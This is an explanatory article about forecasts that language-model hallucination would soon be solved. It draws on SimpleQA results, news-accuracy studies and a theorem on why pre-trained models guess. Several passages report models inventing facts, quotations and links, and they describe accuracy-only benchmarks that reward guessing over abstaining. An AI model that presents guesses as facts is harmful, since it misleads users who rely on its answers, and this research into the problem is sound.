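# Forecasts That Language Model Hallucination Would Soon Be Solved, and Inflated Expectations for Models Such as GPT-5

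## Hallucination and how to score a forecast about it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. From 2023 on, AI developers and commentators forecast that hallucination would disappear within a year or two. Many people also expected each new flagship model, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5, to be much better than the last. Other forecasters predicted that models would always hallucinate.

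An overprediction is a forecast of more progress by a given date than occurs. The common view is that people have mostly underpredicted progress in language models, since skills such as writing code and solving competition mathematics arrived sooner than most forecasters expected. It is therefore puzzling that forecasts about hallucination, some of them from people very close to the technology, were overpredictions.

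### How a language model produces text

Developers train a language model on data rather than programming its answers directly, as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. To produce an answer, the finished model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

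No step in that cycle checks whether a sentence is true. The same calculation produces accurate and invented sentences, and Sharpton and colleagues stress that both are equally fluent. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

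The same models almost never misspell a word. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, while a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with an example: a program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled photographs, but no program, however advanced, can learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph.

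Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, turned this into a theorem about models fresh from pre-training. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as the judge: any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability counts as valid. Let *m* be the share it misjudges. When the model generates text, its error rate is then at least

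2*m* − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. What remains is roughly twice the misjudgement rate, and a model cannot judge birthdays it has never encountered. A related result concerns facts that the training text contains exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts are of that kind, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

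The theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because references to books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Whether a model could stop itself from guessing depends partly on calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. In an earlier version of their work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues reprinted OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards.

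A model with usable information about its own uncertainty can abstain by outputting "I don't know". For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it abstained on everything else, though it would be of little use to most people.

Claude has something like an abstention mechanism. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that Anthropic's researchers found circuits that make the model decline to answer by default, and other features that switch those circuits off when a question concerns something the model has information about. If the model recognises a name but has no relevant facts about it, the circuits can still switch off, and the model then invents an answer.

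Scoring makes hallucination worse because most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rank models by accuracy, the share of all questions they answer correctly. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, guessing gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point that it couldn't get by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

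They also had GPT-5 answer each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would therefore place this version below the original, even though it made about a third as many errors.

### Three faults under one name

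Forecasts about hallucination often lump together faults with different causes. The most familiar is the invented fact, which researchers call extrinsic hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model claiming that "the Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", when no such animal existed.

A model can also misreport a document the user supplied. If an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the model's summary states that the regulator rejected it, the model made the error despite having the correct information. Researchers call this intrinsic hallucination.

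Elementary reasoning errors are a separate category because they can occur even when the model isn't missing a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The answer is 1. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Some other simple tasks remained a problem for longer. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers an international scientific assessment, general-purpose models still failed at counting objects in early 2026.

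These faults need different fixes, so a forecast can come true for one and fail for another. Retrieval, which means fetching documents from a database or the web for the model to base its answer on, should reduce invented facts, but the model can still misread the documents or repeat their errors. For example, *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how Google's AI Overview in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

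Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues treat the letter-counting mistake as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the user's prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as conflict with the training data or the supplied text, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. Suppose a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the document says they took place. A model that answers "Paris" is hallucinating by this definition, although the Games were in Paris. A model whose training data ends in September 2023, and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, is out of date but not hallucinating. Most users would consider the second answer worse. A forecaster who promises the end of "hallucination" in an interview has probably not chosen between these definitions, and the choice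 can determine whether the forecast is scored as correct.

### Why there is no single hallucination rate

Calculating a hallucination rate requires a denominator as well as a definition. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 75 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 48.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
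| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 15% (15 of 100) | 2% (2 of 100) |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | about 17% (15 of 90) | about 4% (2 of 52) |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% (15 of 25) | 4% (2 of 50) |

Depending on the denominator, Model A's hallucination rate is 15% of all questions, 17% of the answers it gave, or 60% of the questions it did not answer correctly. A user can estimate from the first how often to expect a falsehood, and from the second how far to trust an answer. The third measures how often the model gives a false answer rather than abstaining when it lacks the right one. This rate can rise even if the model gives no more false answers. If Model A's developer taught it the answers to the ten questions on which it now abstains, it would have 85 right and 15 wrong, and the third rate would rise from 60% to 100%.

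Published tests calculate hallucination rates with different denominators. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by answers given, while Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of specialist knowledge, divides them by the questions a model did not get right. The choice of denominator can hide large differences between models. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues measured similar rates for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B (48%), and GPT-4o (45%), but the small model declined to answer 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. As a share of all questions, the small model was wrong about 8% of the time and GPT-4o about 43%. GPT-4o also got 53% of the questions right, compared with 9% for the small model.

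Whether model A or model B is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, A leads 60 to 48. If a wrong answer loses three points, B leads 44 to 30. The first rule might suit someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, and the second, or a much harsher one, might suit someone checking a drug dose.

OpenAI published a real pair of this kind, also from SimpleQA, where graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The newer model was slightly less accurate, but its wrong answers as a share of all questions were about a third of the older model's.

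A hallucination rate also depends on whether testers count false answers, false statements within answers, or sessions with at least one false statement. If each statement in a twenty-statement answer independently has a 2% chance of being false, about a third of such answers will contain an error. The benchmark *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which tests AI systems on legal work, reports the share of runs with at least one hallucination. That figure doesn't distinguish a run with one kind of hallucination from a run with ten, so the benchmark also measures how many kinds occurred.

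Measured hallucination rates also depend on the choice of questions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 made-up microbes and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. The models hallucinated on between 0.5% and 92% of the questions. GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown, yet it answered about 44% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. Both results are sound, so someone could cite the first to argue that GPT-5 had solved hallucination, or the second to argue that it had not.

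### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecast needs a claim, a date, a measure and a threshold. The claim has to specify the fault and the models it covers, including whether it means the best model on the market or the typical one, and whether the model has web search. The measure has to include a test and a denominator. The threshold sets how low the rate must go, and it should come with a minimum for correct answers, since a model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero.

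A complete forecast might say that by the end of 2025, the best public model, working without web search, will answer fewer than 5% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and at least 70% correctly. If Models A and B had produced their results on that test, both would fall short, A because it gives too many wrong answers and B because it gives too few correct ones. B would pass if the forecast set no minimum for correct answers.

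People seldom talk like this in interviews or on stage. They usually give a claim and a date, and only imply the threshold with a word or phrase. Suppose that over two years the best model's wrong answers fall from 20% of all questions to 4%, with no loss of accuracy. A forecast that hallucination would get "better" has come true, but it would also have come true at 19%, so the forecaster took almost no risk. Whether errors are now "rare" is arguable. Someone who asks ten questions a day would still get a false answer every two or three days, which is rare enough for trivia but far too often for medicine. "Largely eliminated" sets a higher bar. Four-fifths of the errors are gone, but one question in 25 still gets a false answer. Most listeners probably took the phrase to mean fewer errors than that, so this forecast seems to have failed.

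A forecast that hallucination will be "no longer discussed" predicts what people will talk about, so test scores cannot settle it. The evidence would have to come from news coverage, court rulings, product warnings and research topics. The forecast could come true without any technical progress if users got into the habit of checking everything. It could also fail despite a great deal of progress. A service that gives 100 million answers a day and gets one in a thousand wrong still produces 100,000 false answers daily, and a single one in a court filing can make the news.

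## Altman and Suleyman in 2023: gone within two years

Two of the best-known forecasts about hallucination date from June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his in New Delhi, in answer to a question from the audience. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running the startup Inflection AI, posted his on X. Both companies were building language models, and both men expected hallucination to fade as a problem within about two years.

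### Altman's answer in New Delhi

The question came from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who had spent years getting AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, such as new kinds of biryani. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*, that Bagler told Altman at an event at his university that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe. One invented ingredient can make a dish inedible. Bagler asked for Altman's take on the problem.

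Altman said he thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" within "a year and a half, two years. Something like that." He went on, "But at that point we won't still talk about these." He added that there was a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy, and that the model would need to learn which the user wanted.

"A much, much better place" implies more than a modest improvement, but the reply gives no test or threshold for it. The predicted date, counted from June 2023, falls between December 2024 and June 2025. The boldest part of the reply is the claim that people would no longer be talking about hallucination.

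Bagler's recipes also show a difficulty with the idea that a model can learn when to be creative and when to be accurate. Someone who asks for a new biryani wants a dish nobody has cooked before, made of ingredients that exist and go together, so the same answer has to be both creative and accurate.

Basheer (2023), in *"We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem," Says Sam Altman*, covered the same session for Analytics Vidhya, an Indian data science website. The article quotes Altman as saying "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." This version omits "I think" and the claim about what people would be talking about, replaces "a much, much better place" with "fix", and makes the earliest date six months sooner. O'Brien's quotation is longer and has the hesitations of live speech, so it is probably closer to what Altman said. O'Brien described the answer as "optimism,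 if not an outright commitment", which seems fair. A reader who saw only the headline would think Altman had promised to eliminate hallucination, which he does not do in the fuller quotation.

Two other people in O'Brien's article expected progress but gave no year, so their forecasts could not be proved wrong in 2025. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had written in July 2023 that he was optimistic AI models could learn "over time" to tell fact from fiction. Shane Orlick, president of the AI writing company Jasper, expected steady improvement but perhaps never perfection. Emily Bender, a linguist also cited in the article, thought the problem couldn't be fixed at all.

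### What Suleyman meant by "by 2025"

Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* quotes Suleyman's post and some of the replies. Suleyman wrote that large language model hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He called this "a big deal" and said its implications were far more profound than the threat from models that get things a bit wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered that he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had heard nothing back. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who had founded a search engine, asked Suleyman for relevant papers. Marcus later posted that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still goes wrong 20% of the time. Marcus is the only source for this threshold, and it is unclear what the 20% is a share of.

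The deadline is also ambiguous. In ordinary English, a job due "by 2025" should be finished when the year begins, which would have given the industry about eighteen months. But on 12 October 2023 Suleyman said at The Economic Club of New York (2023) that "probably in the next two years" the industry would "largely eliminate hallucinations entirely", which implies a deadline of October 2025. If his June post meant 1 January 2025, he had since pushed the deadline back by more than nine months without saying so. It is simpler to suppose that he meant some time during 2025 all along. The end of 2025 is therefore the right date for scoring the forecast, as well as the more generous one.

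Suleyman also explained his reasoning in the New York talk. When the moderator asked how worried he was about disinformation, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, he said that he was very worried, but that people should assume developers would soon deal with bias and hallucination, rather than expect to be stuck with them for a decade. He predicted that models would become so controllable that they would have very few unintended biases. He also said that each generation of models used about ten times as much computing power as the one before, and that within five years developers would train models at least 10,000 times larger than GPT-4.

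The argument is that larger models are easier to control and that more controllable models are more truthful. The second step is the weak one. A larger model can store more facts, but it will still get questions whose answers it doesn't have. It may then abstain or guess, and more computing power doesn't determine which.

Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, was optimistic for a different reason. He predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024 because AI companies earn money from businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information. He also took encouragement from the proposed bet, though it seems that no one placed one. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Generative AI's Most Prominent Skeptic Doubles Down*, Marcus says that Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn founder who had also co-founded Inflection AI, offered in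 2023 to bet any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. People turn down bets for many reasons, but a bet would have required both sides to agree on a test. Without an agreed test, the forecasts have to be scored on tests that other people designed for other purposes.

### Short factual questions

One such test is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024, two months before Altman's window opened. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Each question has a single answer that doesn't change over time, and many are obscure. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks on what date Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified gold in the United States.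 A second person answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions where that answer matched the question writer's. After checking 1,000 questions further, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the test was faulty, so even a perfect model would score around 97%.

Hedging does not change the grade for a wrong answer. If a model is asked which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match and names the wrong man, it gets the same mark whether it sounds confident or adds that it is not totally sure. It counts as abstaining only if it names no wrong player.

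The people who wrote SimpleQA's questions for OpenAI saw answers from four of the company's models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They could keep a question only if at least one of the four models got it wrong; otherwise they had to write another. So a 40% error rate on SimpleQA doesn't mean that a model is wrong 40% of the time in ordinary use.

This selection can also make newer models look slightly better by comparison, because it favored questions that the GPT-4 models had missed by bad luck and would have gotten right on a second try. To check that the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested several versions of Claude, and none reached 30%.

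The table below combines their results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview with those for o1 and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). For o1 and GPT-4.5, abstentions are the total minus right and wrong answers.

| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
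| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 99% |

Both o1 and GPT-4.5 came out within Altman's two-year window. Wrong answers fell by about two-fifths in the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a large improvement even if the choice of questions exaggerates it a little. The total improvement since June 2023 was probably greater, but Wei and colleagues tested no model that old.

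The last column shows that when GPT-4.5 didn't give the right answer, it gave a false one 99% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4o. It made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, and it was no more likely to decline the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

That makes GPT-4.5 a fairly direct test of Suleyman's reasoning. OpenAI described it as its largest model yet, attributed its broader knowledge to more computing power and data, and expected it to "hallucinate less" as a result. It did hallucinate less, as one would expect of a model that had learned more facts, but it had not learned to decline to answer, despite the extra computing power.

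Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given about as few wrong answers eight months earlier by abstaining on a third of the questions, but it got fewer than half as many right. By mid-2024, a developer could therefore reduce falsehoods if it accepted a less helpful model. The reasoning model o1 fell between the two models, and its successor o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was wrong more often than o1.

Wei and colleagues also found signs that models had the information they would need to abstain. They asked models the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, an answer given in 70% of attempts, for example, was correct roughly 70% of the time. But when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. A user who asks only once cannot see the uncertainty reflected in how much the answers vary.

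For uses where errors have serious consequences, Wei and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus nine for a wrong one. A model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it gives are right. No model they tested reached that level. GPT-4.5 got about 63% of its answers right and would have scored far below zero.

### Questions about the news

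Models answer SimpleQA's questions from memory, but by 2025 many people were using assistants that could search the web. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested four of them with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Audiences had really asked these questions, which included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, at the very end of Altman's window, when free ChatGPT ran GPT-4o by default.

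Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added a slant. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because its sources were so often missing or misleading. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

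The 45% that newspaper readers mostly saw is not a hallucination rate, because an answer could be counted in it for leaving out context. Even the 20% mixes several faults, which the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) separates. ChatGPT invented a Wikipedia article on EU enlargement goals for 2040 and linked to it, implying an EU policy that doesn't exist. When Copilot said that NATO had 30 members, it was accurately repeating an outdated 2023 news story. Some answers were wrong in more than one way. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply.

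So fewer than 20% of answers contained a significant invented fact. If hallucination were defined more broadly to include any claim that the cited source doesn't support, many of the sourcing faults would also count, and the share could exceed 20%.

The journalists also found significant problems with the quotes in 12% of the answers that contained direct quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity invented or altered three quotations, including one from the city council. Search was supposed to prevent this kind of error, but the assistant made these errors even though it had the right articles.

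Several features of the study probably raised the figures. Many of the questions concerned fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it gave the assistants another opportunity to make mistakes. The judges also had an interest in the outcome. In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Paid versions might have done better than the free ones, though most people use the free ones.

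The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so results from the two ends of Altman's window can be compared. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but chance could explain that drop because there were only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy issues came from Gemini and Copilot. ChatGPT, the product Altman had been asked about, showed no improvement in accuracy, although the BBC had used its enterprise version in the first round and the free one in the second.

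The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the international study. The EBU cites a steeper fall measured by NewsGuard, Crovitz's company, which tests whether chatbots repeat false claims already circulating. As chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, and the rate of false information nearly doubled. Crovitz's predicted turn for 2024 had not happened. Repeating a falsehood is different from inventing one, but a model that always answers is more likely to do either.

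### Whether people stopped talking about it

OpenAI's own announcements are enough to settle this part of Altman's forecast. Twenty months after Altman spoke in New Delhi, the company introduced GPT-4.5 with a chart of hallucination rates near the top of the page. The press picked it up immediately, and the technology site Futurism reported that the model was lying in more than one of every three answers. That misreads the figure, which applies to questions chosen for their difficulty, but the coverage shows that people were still ready to talk about the problem. Three months after the forecast's two-year window closed, OpenAI published an explanation of why models hallucinate, and the EBU's study followed in October.

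People have kept talking about hallucination since. In 2026 Anthropic published a study based on interviews with more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and hallucination was their top concern, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*. This doesn't show that models were hallucinating as much as before, because people had begun to rely on them for more important work, and a rare error in a contract is more worrying than frequent errors in a poem. Altman seems to have assumed that concern would fall along with the error rate, but greater use raised it.

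### What both men said later

Altman was less confident in ChatGPT than the headline about fixing it suggests. At the New Delhi event, he joked that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

Shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman explained why the company didn't just train its models to be cautious. He said a developer could do "the naïve thing" and get a model never to say anything it wasn't completely sure of, "but it won't have the magic that people like so much." Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quoted the remark in an investigation for The New Yorker in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes the investigation's main subject as whether people close to Altman thought they could trust him.

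The remark is broadly consistent with the answer Altman gave Bagler, in which he had already spoken of a balance between creativity and accuracy. But if OpenAI could get a model to keep quiet when unsure, and held back because users preferred one that answered, then his forecast of when hallucination would fade was partly about a commercial choice in which he had a large say. The SimpleQA results fit this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained often and GPT-4.5 almost never, which is hard to explain by a lack of know-how at OpenAI.

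Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, where he set a much higher bar than the one Marcus had reported. In *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, he advised startups that an "80% prototype" can look good, but a real consumer product has to be consistently very high quality. As soon as it gets something wrong or has a hallucination, he said, "that destroys the illusion and it breaks trust". He was talking about products in general, so the 80% isn't a hallucination rate. Even so, his standard is hard to reconcile with a definition under which a model that fails one time in five has largely eliminated the problem. In *Agents of action*, his outlook for 2025, he expected a big year for AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, but warned that useful agents still faced "many formidable hurdles".

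### Defence and verdict

Altman's best defence is that he promised improvement and delivered it. He hedged with "I think" and "something like that", and he never said that hallucination would end. On OpenAI's own test, wrong answers fell from 61% of questions to 37% between two models released less than a year apart. Assistants' answers also became easier to check, as the number without a direct link to a source fell from 25 in the BBC's first round to one in the second. In Altman's third claim, "these" could charitably be read as the crude errors of 2023, such as a nonsensical ingredient in a recipe, rather than hallucination as a whole.

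Altman was right that hallucination would improve but too optimistic about how much. "Much, much better" suggests a change that an ordinary user would notice. Someone who asked free ChatGPT about the news in June 2025 got an answer with a significant accuracy problem about one time in five, and the BBC's figures show no gain for ChatGPT over the preceding six months. His claim that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations was wrong even on the charitable reading, because inventing quotations and naming a dead pope as the current one are crude errors too.

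Suleyman came close to being right if his forecast is read as generously as possible, with the end of 2025 as the deadline, 20% as the threshold, and assistants with web search as the models in question. Half a year before that deadline, the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 20% of their news answers, and only some of those problems were inventions. Even without search, GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell below 20% of questions in the researchers' answer-twice experiment described earlier. But the product did not work that way, and when GPT-5 answered only once, it was wrong on more than 40% of the questions.

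At the start of 2025 he was wrong even by the 20% threshold, since the BBC had just found significant accuracy issues in 31% of answers, and o1, then OpenAI's newest model, was wrong on 44% of SimpleQA. By the end of the year he had arguably met it. But his post didn't mention 20%, and he told the audience in New York "entirely". As his readers and listeners would have understood it, his forecast failed by a wide margin on either date.

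## Sutskever and Habib: better training as the fix

Altman gave no method in New Delhi, and Suleyman relied mainly on larger models. Two other forecasters focused on one step in training, the use of human feedback. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that it would teach models not to hallucinate. But Raza Habib, who ran the London startup Humanloop, thought that models learned to gauge their own uncertainty early in training, and that developers then accidentally erased this ability by using human feedback.

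### Two forecasts about post-training

The journalist Craig Smith interviewed Sutskever shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and HackerNoon published the edited transcript as *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*. Smith said he had asked ChatGPT about himself, and that it correctly described him as a journalist but credited him with awards he had never won. Sutskever replied that he was not that confident such limitations "will still be with us two years from now".

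According to Sutskever, pre-training gives a model a great deal of knowledge about the world but does not make it good at producing answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people try the model out, and training makes the kinds of answer they dislike less likely. Sutskever was "quite hopeful" that OpenAI could end hallucination by "simply improving" this step, and he saw "quite a high chance" that the approach would "address hallucinations completely".

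He also hedged. He asked whether the model would really learn, and answered "let's find out". Later he allowed that "some other variant" of the training might be what worked. He mentioned the two years in a reply about the limits of language models in general, so the date is loose. Taken literally, the two years ended in early 2025.

*AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) reported the argument Habib made at a Fortune conference in London on 16 April 2024. He said a model is "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers train it on human preferences, and that this training then undoes the calibration. "So the knowledge is kind of there already," he said, and developers had to work out how to preserve it. When pressed on how long that would take, he answered, "Within a year."

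It is unclear whether he expected a method that worked in a laboratory by April 2025, or chatbots that no longer invented things. The word "solvable" in Royle's headline suggests a method, but she opens by promising that readers "won't need to worry" for much longer, which suggests chatbots.

Habib's evidence, the GPT-4 calibration results described earlier, had been public for a year in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". But the report also contains evidence for Sutskever's view. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF, which then improved its score a great deal. On school and professional exams, GPT-4 scored about the same on average before and after RLHF, which suggests that RLHF neither added nor removed much knowledge.

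These findings are compatible. A person rating answers can recognise a popular myth and mark it down, but cannot tell whether an obscure person's birthday is right without looking it up, and may well prefer a confident date to an admission of ignorance. Human feedback would then remove the errors that raters notice while encouraging those they miss.

Habib's remedy is also incomplete. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it answers with one of those dates, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A developer who preserves calibration still has to get the model to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low.

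### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem, described earlier, shows that a pre-trained model's error rate is at least 2*m* minus the ratio of valid to erroneous statements minus δ, where *m* is the share of test statements the model misjudges and δ is its departure from calibration.

The proof compares how much each mistake adds to the model's error rate when it judges statements with how much it adds when it generates them. The model accepts a statement as valid if it assigns it a probability above 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of erroneous statements. Erroneous statements make up half the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2*K*) of it.

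Each error the model accepts as valid adds 1/(2*K*) to its error rate on the test. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/*K*, so it also produces the error more than 1/*K* of the time when it writes. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging, which explains the 2 in the formula.

The model can also reject a valid statement by giving it too little probability. Suppose the statements it wrongly rejects make up a share *b* of the training text. They add *b*/2 to its error rate on the test, because valid statements make up only half of the test. If the model is calibrated, the statements below the threshold have a total probability of about *b* when it writes, as they do in the training text. Valid statements can account for very little of that total, since each has a probability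 of at most 1/*K*, so the rest must be errors. The model therefore writes errors at a rate of about *b*, again twice the amount added to its test error rate, minus δ and the small share that valid statements take up.

For the unknown birthday, *K* is 364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and classifies half the test incorrectly (*m* = 1/2). The minimum error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, with one valid date and a δ of zero. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

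In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against a model that always outputs "I don't know". This model never makes an error, but it misjudges nearly every valid statement. It outputs only a phrase that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the theorem still holds. A model can therefore avoid errors by abandoning calibration in this sense. Pre-training discourages this, so post-training has to bring it about.

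This partly vindicates Sutskever. A developer should want post-training to change the probabilities a model learned from text, so GPT-4's loss of calibration was not bad in itself. The problem was the lack of abstention. Even GPT-4o, a later version, hardly ever declined to answer questions on SimpleQA.

The companion result, about facts that appear only once in the training text, builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are for people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthday never appears there, and the model can only guess the answers to those questions.

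The exact bound is a little lower than 20%. It subtracts δ, 2/364, and a term that shrinks as the number of training examples, *N*, grows:

(35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N*

With a million birthday examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the minimum error rate from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, the term is about 1.5 points and the minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, given enough examples, some calibrated model can have an error rate of about 20%, so the minimum can't be much higher than that.

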